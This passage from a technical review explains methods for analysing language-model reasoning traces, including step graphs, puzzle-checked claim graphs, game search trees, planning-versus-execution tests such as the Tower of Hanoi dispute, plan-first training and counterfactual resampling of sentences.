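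### From a trace to a graph

Labels describe steps one at a time. To show how the steps depend on each other, researchers turn the trace into a graph, where each step is a node and each dependency is an edge from an earlier step to a later one. *ReasoningFlow* has eight types of node and 14 types of edge.

A language model divides the trace into steps and labels each one. Another model then takes the steps one by one and lists the earlier steps that each draws on, with the type of each link, or edge. QwQ-32B's traces on the 2024 AIME averaged 456 steps, which allows more than 100,000 possible edges. In practice, steps had only 1.3 to 2.0 incoming edges on average. Under the 2025 paper's rule for choosing edges, a step's predecessors should explain every symbol and pronoun in it, so that a reader can judge the step from those predecessors alone.

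Suppose the problem is to find the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 30 cm and a length of 9 cm.

| Step | Text | Type | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll find the width, then multiply it by the length. | Planning | Question (proceed) |
| 2 | The width is 30 − 9 = 21. | Reasoning | Question (infer), 1 (execute) |
| 3 | No, half the perimeter is 15, so the width is 15 − 9 = 6. | Reasoning | Question (infer), 1 (execute), 2 (attack) |
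| 4 | The area is 9 × 6 = 54. | Reasoning | Question (infer), 1 (execute), 3 (infer) |
| 5 | The answer is 54 cm². | Conclusion | 4 (infer) |

An "infer" edge links a premise to a result, and an "execute" edge links a plan to a step that carries it out. An "attack" edge marks a correction, and a "proceed" edge links a plan to whatever prompted it. Following the "infer" edges back from step 5 leads to step 4, step 3 and the question, but not to step 2, so the final argument doesn't use the wrong width. If step 4 had been 9 × 21 = 189, the path would have included step 2 and the error would have affected the answer.

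The graph places the mistake in execution because the plan in step 1 is sound. But as with the miscount at the round table, the same mistake could easily have been in the planning node, for example if step 1 had said, "I'll subtract the length from the perimeter, then multiply."

Lee and colleagues applied the scheme automatically to 1,260 traces from five models, including the full R1. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to a correct one. A grader that rejects every trace containing an error would therefore reject many sound final arguments.

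These percentages depend on the edges, the least reliable part of the graph. One missing edge can make an error look unused when the answer relied on it. The team scored the automatic labels against the hand-made ones using F1, which combines the share of proposed labels that are correct with the share of correct labels found. The score was 0.865 for node types but only 0.646 for edges. When the team instead corrected 30 automatic graphs by hand, the edge score rose to 0.869, but someone correcting a draft may accept a plausible edge they would not have drawn themselves.

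### Graphs that a program can partly check

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a language model's judgement by using logic puzzles. Each node is a single claim, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", which a puzzle program can check.

The method first uses pattern matching and a language model to extract claims from the trace, then discards any that the text doesn't support. Next, a language model reads the trace up to each claim and either names the rule and earlier claims that justify it or records it as merely stated. If the rule needs a premise that the trace never mentions, the language model inserts a placeholder for it. Finally, the puzzle program checks the claims.

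The team built graphs for Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 on Tents, a puzzle about placing tents beside trees on a grid. For solved puzzles, they measured how directly the written argument leads to the solution:

η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

|V| is the number of claims in the graph, and |C*| is the smallest number of claims that states the full solution. To get H, imagine sharing one unit of weight among the claims that have no premises and letting it flow along the edges, splitting equally wherever they fork. H is the entropy of the total flow through each claim, a measure of how widely it spreads. If it spreads evenly over the whole graph, H equals log |V| and η is 0. If it is spread evenly over only |C*| claims, η is 1.

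Two traces from the same model can solve the same puzzle but have very different values of η. Across traces, η had almost no correlation with length (r = −0.05). Longer traces tended to contain more checking relative to the reasoning that supported the solution (r = 0.53), which neither accuracy nor token counts would have shown.

The claims in these graphs are more reliable than the edges connecting them. The researchers checked 200 rule applications by hand and found 75.5% fully correct, counting even one missing premise as an error. If these errors were independent, only about a third of four-inference chains would have none.

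### Search trees from a board game

Games show planning more directly, because a plan in a game is a sequence of moves and replies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play a version of four-in-a-row on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, where players can use any empty cell. Every pair of models played four games. Full traces were available for 14 of the models, including R1-0528, giving 9,696 traces in total.

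GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, with the player's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, the player's next moves at depth 3, and so on. The researchers compared the results with 140 trees that an annotator had made by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the annotator's exactly in 75.0% of cases, and the typical mismatch was a single move.

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people playing the same game planned 4 to 6 moves ahead, with experts looking further ahead than beginners. Models that considered a larger number of first moves won more often, but depth made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for that number.

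The comparison with humans is indirect because the studies measured search depth differently. The earlier research inferred people's depth by fitting a computational model to their moves, whereas Chen and colleagues estimated the language models' depth from their written reasoning, which would miss any latent planning.

The team then tested whether the written lookahead helped to predict the chosen move. They gave every board position a score, h, based on features such as three pieces in a row. A full-tree rule works backwards from the end of each branch:

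- V(s) = h(s) if the branch ends at position s.
- V(s) = the highest value among the next positions if it is the player's turn.
- V(s) = the lowest value among the next positions if it is the opponent's turn.

A "myopic" rule uses only the score immediately after the first move. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's best reply cuts this to 1. Move B leads to a position worth 3, which the best reply cuts to 2. The myopic rule chooses A, and the full-tree rule chooses B.

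The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model with enough data to test. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite in people.

To test cause and effect, the researchers deleted parts of traces from three models and had the models choose a move again. Deleting all discussion of the chosen move and the final decision changed the move in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences cut those rates to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered them by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

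A paragraph about a first move can contain an evaluation that the model reached by looking further ahead, so restoring the paragraph might also restore the result of the deeper search. That possibility does not explain why the myopic rule predicted moves better. Still, the study covers only one game, and the models may use their lookahead in a way that the full-tree rule doesn't capture.

### Coding traces at scale

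Board games show only one kind of reasoning. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) coded traces from a wide range of problems for the presence of 28 "cognitive elements" taken from psychology, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from a goal, and judging whether an approach is going well. The current version of the paper covers 192,212 traces from 18 models, including 10,597 from R1, up from 171,485 traces from 17 models in the first version.

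GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 if it was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Longer traces contain more of almost everything, so the researchers divided the scores by the logarithm of the trace's length.

They also recorded people thinking aloud on 30 problems and compared the resulting 1,346 traces with traces from 15 models on the same problems. R1 was not one of the 15. After the adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. People showed more awareness of their circumstances and of their own knowledge. However, people often leave well-practised steps unsaid, which may explain some of the difference.

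The study's first version had only 54 human traces. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported from that version that people used more abstraction than models. The result reversed in the larger matched sample, where models scored 0.79 on abstraction and people 0.49. Claims that models lack a particular mental skill seem to depend heavily on which people and problems researchers choose for comparison.

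This study also drew graphs, but their edges show only whether one passage follows, contains or overlaps another. They can show that a model usually starts building a solution before setting out the problem, as Li and colleagues found, but not whether the solution relied on anything written earlier. Successful traces more often set out the problem first. Prompting the strongest models to follow the order of successful traces raised their accuracy on loosely defined problems by 9.7 percentage points, but weaker models lost accuracy. For questions without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 judged each response against an answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the gain may come from answering more like Claude.

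### Tagging steps as the model writes

Belkhiter and colleagues wanted labels fast enough to stop a model once it had probably found the answer. Their method builds on *Step-Tagging* (2025), an earlier paper on the same tagger. GPT-4o-mini helped to devise 13 types of step and labelled example traces, and the researchers trained a small, fast classifier on those labels. It sorts steps into "constructive" ones, which restate the problem or recall definitions, "evaluative" ones, which verify or conclude, and everything else. After each step, the system calculates

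R = constructive steps so far / (constructive + evaluative steps so far)

With eight constructive steps and two evaluative ones, R is 0.8. If R fails to stay above a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, the system ends the trace and asks for an answer.

The idea came from asking models for their best answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared about a third of the way through on average, and evaluative steps became much more common after that. On standard benchmarks, stopping early cut token use by 20–50% with little loss of accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of maths problems, it cut token use by 10–37% but lowered accuracy by 4–14%. The team applied the stopping rule to finished traces in the main experiments, but also built a version that runs live.

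The classifier's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across models and datasets, but they measure only how well it reproduces GPT-4o-mini's labels. Those labels agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.601, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the team did not check them against human judgements. A tag can help decide when to stop even if it doesn't correctly describe what the step does.

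### Wording and function

All these methods assume that the wording of a step reveals its function, and to some extent it does. Phrases like "but I am not sure", for example, tend to reflect whether an earlier step was correct. In the *ReasoningFlow* data, 78.1% of the steps that a reasoning model later commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was unsure about and 45.6% of those it criticised.

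But the same words can serve different purposes. A simple program that Chen and colleagues used to collect every board coordinate found 18.1 per trace, while a human annotator found only 6.3 moves under consideration. Most of the other coordinates came from descriptions of the board. Their deletion experiment also shows that a step may not have the effect it appears to have. Removing paragraphs such as "I'll play X", which look like the point of decision, changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns because the rest of the trace had already determined the choice.

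Edges have the same problem. Lee and colleagues compared their edges with a measure from *Thought Anchors* that blocks a model's attention to one sentence and records how its predictions for later sentences change. On QwQ-32B's AIME traces, the measure predicted their edges little better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours did. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives its main predictor of reasoning quality only the graph, not the text. Wording can still affect the result, because the edges' types and strengths come from an interpretation of the text.

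Even if every node and edge in a graph is correct, a checker can establish only whether the written argument is valid. In the rectangle example, it could confirm that 54 follows from a perimeter of 30 and a length of 9, and that the false width of 21 does not affect the result. It could not establish that the model reached 54 this way, because a model that had memorised the answer could write the same five steps, which would give the same graph.

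## Separating planning from execution with controlled tasks and two-stage systems

Researchers can use labels and graphs to separate planning from execution after the model has finished. They can also design a test beforehand so that only one of the two can go wrong. They can give the model a plan and count its mistakes in carrying it out, or keep the executor fixed and change the plan. Either method gives them a second measurement to help separate planning errors from execution errors, which a single accuracy score combines.

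### Supplying the plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model has nothing to plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words and must add their numbers to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39. The list of words is the plan, because it fixes what to look up and in what order, so the model only has to look up the numbers, add them and keep track of the total.

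The researchers first switched off written reasoning and gave one word per turn to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needs no knowledge that a small model lacks. In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers.

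In another version, the model received the whole list at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list it could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words. R1, which has the same base model, managed more than 100. Among the closed reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. R1's trace therefore seems to help on this task, if only as a place to write down intermediate totals.

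A network could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one at a time. The team therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably can't be shortened in that way. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it.

### How small errors limit long tasks

Sinha and colleagues use a simple formula to connect accuracy on one step with the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the length it completes with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

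H · ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, a model with step accuracy p = 0.99 has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has a horizon of about 693. On a benchmark of one-step questions, these models would look almost equal, scoring 99% and 99.9%. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish.

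The formula also gives the step error rate implied by a given horizon. GPT-5's 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy correspond to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps, and R1's 100 steps to about one in 450. The horizon depends on the accuracy threshold. A model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a horizon of 22 steps at the 80% threshold and 69 at the 50% threshold.

These figures depend on errors being independent, but they weren't in the turn-by-turn test. At a constant 99% accuracy, Qwen3-32B would have lasted 69 turns, but it lasted 15. When the researchers scored each turn separately, counting a correct addition to a wrong total as right, accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

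To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, presumably because of the longer text. It fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect "self-conditioning", meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled the length well but still made more errors when the history contained errors.

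Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success rather than a plausible continuation of the text. Another is that the software deletes each turn's trace before the next turn begins, so the model works on each turn afresh. If the second reason matters more, the result is less reassuring about R1's long traces, because nothing is deleted within a single trace and an early miscount, like the one at the round table, stays in the context until the end.

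The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, which makes it too pessimistic when a model corrects its mistakes. Reasoning models often do this, so they can finish tasks that their raw error rate suggests they would fail. The formula is too optimistic, however, when one error makes later errors more likely.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The difference between planning and execution was central to a 2025 argument about whether reasoning models really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The shortest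 solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks.

A program checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models' traces became shorter, even though most were well below the 64,000-token limit.

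The team then put the solution algorithms for Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle into the prompt, so the models only had to follow them. Accuracy didn't improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because working out a method should take more computation than following one, and they concluded that the models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps.

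The result makes sense if the models already knew the method, because a supplied plan would then add nothing. Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, and Sinha and colleagues interpret the experiment this way, noting that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they made a mistake. A constant error rate per move is also enough to produce a collapse as the puzzle grows. With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would have a 77% chance of completing the eight-disk puzzle, 36% for ten disks and less than 2% for twelve.

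*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of such a slip. With reasoning off, Qwen3-4B followed the standard solution to the seven-disk puzzle for 22 moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves, and at move 63 its output stated that all the disks had reached the target peg, although the puzzle takes 127 moves.

Execution errors don't explain everything in the Apple study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant error rate would put the first error at about the same point in both. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may never have learned a method for them, which would be a planning failure.

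*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that listing every move measures mechanical output, not the difficulty of the problem. It reports a preliminary test, which did not include R1, in which four models wrote correct programs for solving the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves within 64,000 tokens would have left fewer than two tokens per move. However, the token limit can't account for failures at eight disks, and writing a program shows only that a model knows the plan, because the computer carries it out.

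Another objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. Six or more pairs can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three, so a score of zero on those puzzles is not evidence about the model. Failure on the 11-move puzzle still counts as evidence because that puzzle has a solution.

The puzzle sizes at which these models collapsed apply to models from early 2025 and are not a fixed limit. If GPT-5 could make Hanoi moves as reliably as it adds numbers in the running-sum test, it would complete the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time.

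### Tasks that require a search

Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a fixed procedure, so it is a poor test of planning. Blocksworld, a standard problem in AI planning, asks for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. It solved 97.8% of them, but only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

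A constant error rate per step can't produce a drop that large. Even if every short problem had taken only two steps, a score of 97.8% would imply a step accuracy of about 98.9%, and the model would complete 64% of 40-step plans. As the problems grew, either finding the plan must have become harder or the model must have become less reliable. The early version of o1-preview also seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered the score.

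Changing the wording also lowered the model's accuracy. When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the short problems by renaming the objects and actions, o1-preview solved only 52.8%, although the problems had the same structure and needed plans of the same length. With random strings as names and a more formal task description, it solved 37.3%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every version in about a quarter of a second per problem.

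Planning may itself consist of more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, examined this with ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions of eight types. Some questions ask which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others ask what could ever become true, or what must be true at some point in every successful plan.

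The researchers analysed the answers with item response models, which educational testers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. Each combination of a language model and a prompting method counted as one test-taker. In the simplest version, test-taker i has a single ability θ_i, question j has a difficulty b_j, and the probability of a right answer is

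p = σ(θ_i − b_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The team compared this with models that have several abilities. In some, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. In the rest, a right answer needs every ability, so the probabilities multiply. With two abilities this gives

p = σ(θ_i1 − b_j1) × σ(θ_i2 − b_j2)

For a test-taker who is 2 units above the difficulty on one ability and 1 unit below it on the other, multiplying the two probabilities of success gives 0.88 × 0.27, or about 0.24. If the strength could offset the weakness, the combined margin of 1 unit would give a probability of 0.73.

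The version that multiplies two abilities fitted best after a penalty for complexity. Versions with three or four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better, so the choice of two partly reflects a preference for simplicity.

Huang and colleagues define operational reasoning as judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, and structural enumeration as surveying the states that a problem allows. Multiplying these two abilities resembles the formula A = P × E, but they don't correspond exactly to execution and planning. Operational reasoning is close to the skill of carrying out a step correctly, while structural enumeration is the part of planning that requires looking beyond the next step.

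Operational reasoning improved with model size and longer traces, but structural enumeration hardly changed. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and R1 was not among the models tested, so structural enumeration might still improve in bigger models.

To test their interpretation, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the states that could arise. Its accuracy on questions about what could become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a false list lowered accuracy. When the model had to produce the list itself by writing a program, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because its programs misrepresented the problem or listed the wrong states. The researchers conclude that the model can read such a list but can't produce one.

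The evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from one type of structural question and is weaker for the other two. With a complete list, accuracy barely changed on one of these two (from 53.8% to 52.3%) and rose only from 6.9% to 10.0% on the other.

The format of a question also affects what it measures. On the hardest structural questions, models that reasoned in writing were right 63% of the time when they only had to answer yes or no, but about 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and a model has much less searching to do when the benchmark supplies candidate answers.

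### Training a model to plan first

Other researchers make the plan a separate output. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-Execute Chain*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with their usual reasoning mode off, to write a short plan and then a detailed solution. If c is the question, π the plan and e the execution, the probability of the whole output is

p(π, e | c) = p(π | c) × p(e | π, c)

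This equation holds for any text split into two parts, including R1's traces. It separates planning from execution only if the first part contains the strategy and the second part depends on it. Yang and colleagues designed their training to meet both conditions.

One way to create training examples is to summarise a finished solution as a plan and put the summary first. A model trained on such examples scored only 0.499 out of 1 for following its own plans. The solutions had not come from the plans, so the model learned to write solutions without using them. The researchers then had a model write a new solution from each plan, and training on these examples raised the score to 0.998. A sensible plan at the top of a solution therefore doesn't prove that the solution follows from it.

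The split did not reduce final accuracy. After reinforcement learning that gave extra weight to the plan, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.5% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 60.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

It also reduced the computation needed for search, since the system could try many short plans and write out few full solutions. On the 2024 AIME, the best version scored 53.3% with about 12,400 tokens per question, while a method that searches through full solutions scored 50.0% with 71,300. The competition has only 30 problems, so the scores differ by one problem, and the reduction in tokens is the more convincing result. These figures are corrected, because an experimental error affected the search results in an earlier version of the paper.

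The drawback is that the model carries out a bad plan in full. R1 can change its method halfway, which makes its plan harder to identify but gives it a chance to recover.

### Judging a plan by its effect on an executor

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, use two copies of a model for the two jobs. One copy, the planner, writes the reasoning. The other, the executor, turns it into an answer and doesn't change during training. The planner's reward in this system, called TraceLift, is

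R = 0.5 · V + 0.5 · Q · u

V is 1 if the executor's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Q is a separate model's rating of the quality of the reasoning, from 0 to 1. The "uplift", u, is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts.

Suppose the executor succeeds in all three attempts with the reasoning and in one of three without it, so that u is 0.67. With Q at 0.9 and a correct answer, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.8. If the executor does equally well without the reasoning, u is 0 and the reward is 0.5, however high Q is.

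On four programming benchmarks, a Qwen2.5-7B planner trained with this reward had a combined score of 54.9%, compared with 52.3% for one trained only on whether the answer was correct. Keeping Q but removing u lowered the score to 51.6%, so rewarding reasoning for looking good was no better than ignoring its quality. It may not have been worse either, since the 0.7-point gap is smaller than the 1.7 points lost by estimating uplift from five attempts instead of three.

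When a language model grades the planning in R1's traces, a high grade doesn't necessarily mean that the plan helped. But uplift measures how useful the reasoning is to one particular executor, so it doesn't evaluate the plan alone.

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) held the executor fixed in a more realistic setting. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that doesn't write a reasoning trace, try to fix 500 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model always worked inside the same version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and only the source of the plan changed.

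| Source of the plan | Issues fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 |
| The executor itself | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 |

The best plans added 15 percentage points. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the quality of the plans, but the planners could also explore the code for up to 500 turns before the executor began. A plan that names the faulty file includes findings from that exploration as well as a strategy, so some of the gain may come from work normally counted as execution.

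Sonnet's plans also worked better than those of Opus, the more capable model. The researchers suggest that Opus may leave out details that a 30-billion-parameter executor needs. If so, a plan's quality depends partly on which model executes it, and one cannot measure P and E separately and multiply them.

The team also trained the executor on 576 successful examples from another model, GLM-4.7. Training on the planning turns alone raised its score without a plan from 42.8% to 53.8%, but asking it to write a plan first brought no further gain. Training on both planning and execution gave 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one.

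Thangarajah and colleagues say the planning turns taught the model "implicit planning", meaning habits such as when to stop exploring and start editing. This differs from the implicit plans of Maar and colleagues, which are representations in a model's activations. The model may also simply have learned to use Claude Code's tools better, since it explored code with them during the planning turns.

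### Do agents follow their own plans?

A written plan is useful to an evaluator only if the executor follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B followed their own plans on household tasks in a simulator, two sets of web tasks, and SWE-bench Verified. Each model wrote a plan and then worked in a standard loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. A program checked whether the actions matched the plan's steps in order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

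The abstract reports that 22–45% of runs kept to the plan on three of the benchmarks, but the full results go as low as 12%, for Gemma on SWE-bench. Rates were higher on WebArena, one of the sets of web tasks, at 42% to 68%. Runs kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, DeepSeek's model kept to 37% of plans with four or five steps, 21% of those with six or seven, and none of the few longer ones.

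The horizon formula can account for most of that decline. If the model had an 81% chance of following each step, it would complete about 39% of the shorter plans and 26% of those with six or seven steps. The model may therefore follow each step as reliably in long plans as in short ones, but complete fewer long plans because they give it more chances to deviate.

The percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. On 100 household runs, the checking program's agreement with two human annotators was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.31 and 0.34), and the annotators agreed with each other hardly more (0.35). Leaving a plan can also be the right decision, for example when the plan is to fetch a cup from the cupboard but the agent sees one on the table.

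Having a plan made little difference in this loop. DeepSeek's model succeeded in 48% of household tasks with a plan and 44% without one, and on SWE-bench it did slightly worse with a plan (36.0% against 38.4%). A language model's ratings of the household plans correlated only weakly with success (at most 0.18).

Results improved when software enforced the plan's structure. One version broke the task into subgoals and gave each to a separate worker, which raised DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks from 48% to 84%. Another tried several plans for each task and kept the best run, reaching 92%. Its lead over the first version may come from the extra attempts rather than better planning. The version with subgoals reached 96% when it could retry each task three times.

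### What carries over to R1

In a two-stage system, an evaluator can check the plan on its own, or swap it for another and measure what changes. This doesn't make the planner more transparent, because the evaluator still can't tell from a plan's text why the network chose it over another. The planner might have worked out the answer first and then written a plan to match, much as happened in the faulty training examples for the Explore-Execute Chain.

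Results from these systems may also not apply to a model whose planning and execution haven't been separated. Training a model to plan first changes it. Before Yang and colleagues adapted the reinforcement learning to the new format, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.7%, compared with 60.0% for the version without the split. R1 also plans and calculates in one long trace, whereas Yang and colleagues switched reasoning off and the executor in the DCAS study doesn't write a trace.

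The running-sum test included the full R1, but it measured how reliably R1 looks up and adds numbers when following someone else's plan. To find out whether R1's own plan affected its answer, researchers have to change that plan within R1's trace.

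## Resampling a trace to find the steps that change the answer

Before changing a trace, researchers can use forced answering to find out when the answer appears in it. They cut the trace off after a given sentence, add a prompt such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete it. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the model's best guess develops, and a sentence counts as important if the guesses just after it differ from those just before it.

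*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of small Qwen2.5 models, reports how often a model solved school word problems when it was given none, some or all of a correct solution and had to answer immediately. It was right 2% of the time with no steps, 5% with one, 27% with two, 53% with three, 77% with four and 99% with the complete solution.

The opening step added only three percentage points by this measure, even though the opening step of a word problem often determines which quantities to combine, and everything later depends on that choice. Forced answering credits whichever step finishes the work, so it misses early steps whose effect comes later. When Bogdan and colleagues forced 100 answers after each sentence of their traces, calculations produced the largest shifts. But those calculations may have been inevitable once the model had chosen its method.

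Forced answering is better at showing when the model has reached an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) use a similar method that takes little compute, reading the model's scores for possible answers after each step. In several families of reasoning models, they often found a single step, well before the end of the trace, at which the model's changing guesses settled into a stable, confident answer. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) applies both forced answering and probes to the full-size R1.

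### Letting the model continue from each sentence

To give early steps their due, the model has to finish its reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues do this with rollouts, which are complete continuations sampled from a chosen point in the trace. For a sentence S_i, the procedure is:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence before S_i and sample 100 rollouts. Each begins with a new sentence, T_i, where S_i used to be.
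2. Keep the trace up to and including S_i and sample another 100.
3. From the rollouts without S_i, drop those in which T_i means much the same as S_i.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A)]

Here A′ is the final answer when a different sentence replaces S_i, and A is the final answer when S_i stays. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

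D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over all possible answers a, and the result is zero when the distributions are identical.

Suppose a problem has two likely answers, 19 and 20. With the sentence in place, 90 of 100 rollouts end in 19 and 10 in 20. Without it, 60 end in 19 and 40 in 20. Of those 100 rollouts, however, 40 open with a paraphrase of the missing sentence, and 36 of these 40 reach 19. Dropping them leaves 60 rollouts, with 24 ending in 19 and 36 in 20, or 40% and 60%. The importance is then

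0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ −0.32 + 1.08 ≈ 0.75

Without the filter it would be only 0.31, because the model often puts the same idea back straight away.

The filter is rough. A small language model converts each sentence to a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. That threshold is the median similarity across all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of the replacements count as different by construction.

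The method's main strength is that both sets of rollouts start from the same text and the same activations. Random sampling makes a single trace hard to interpret, but here it works like random assignment in a medical trial, so a difference in the answers must come from the sentence or from chance. A sentence that announces a plan will get a low importance score if the model already holds that plan latently and will produce the same answer whatever it writes next.

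### Planning sentences and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition questions. They chose ten problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, because a sentence can't change the answer much if the model always gives the same one. They took 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each problem, and ignored everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer.

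Of the eight categories described earlier, plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and calculation. This is almost the reverse of the forced-answer result. The two results are consistent if a planning sentence determines which calculation comes next and the calculation then produces an answer that was already likely. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same problems.

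The small number of problems is one reason for caution. Another is that the model rarely replaces a calculation with anything very different, so the filter can leave fewer than ten rollouts to compare, which makes the estimate unreliable. The labels may also be biased in favour of planning, because GPT-4o could see which remarks the model later acted on and may have put plans that the model didn't follow in other categories.

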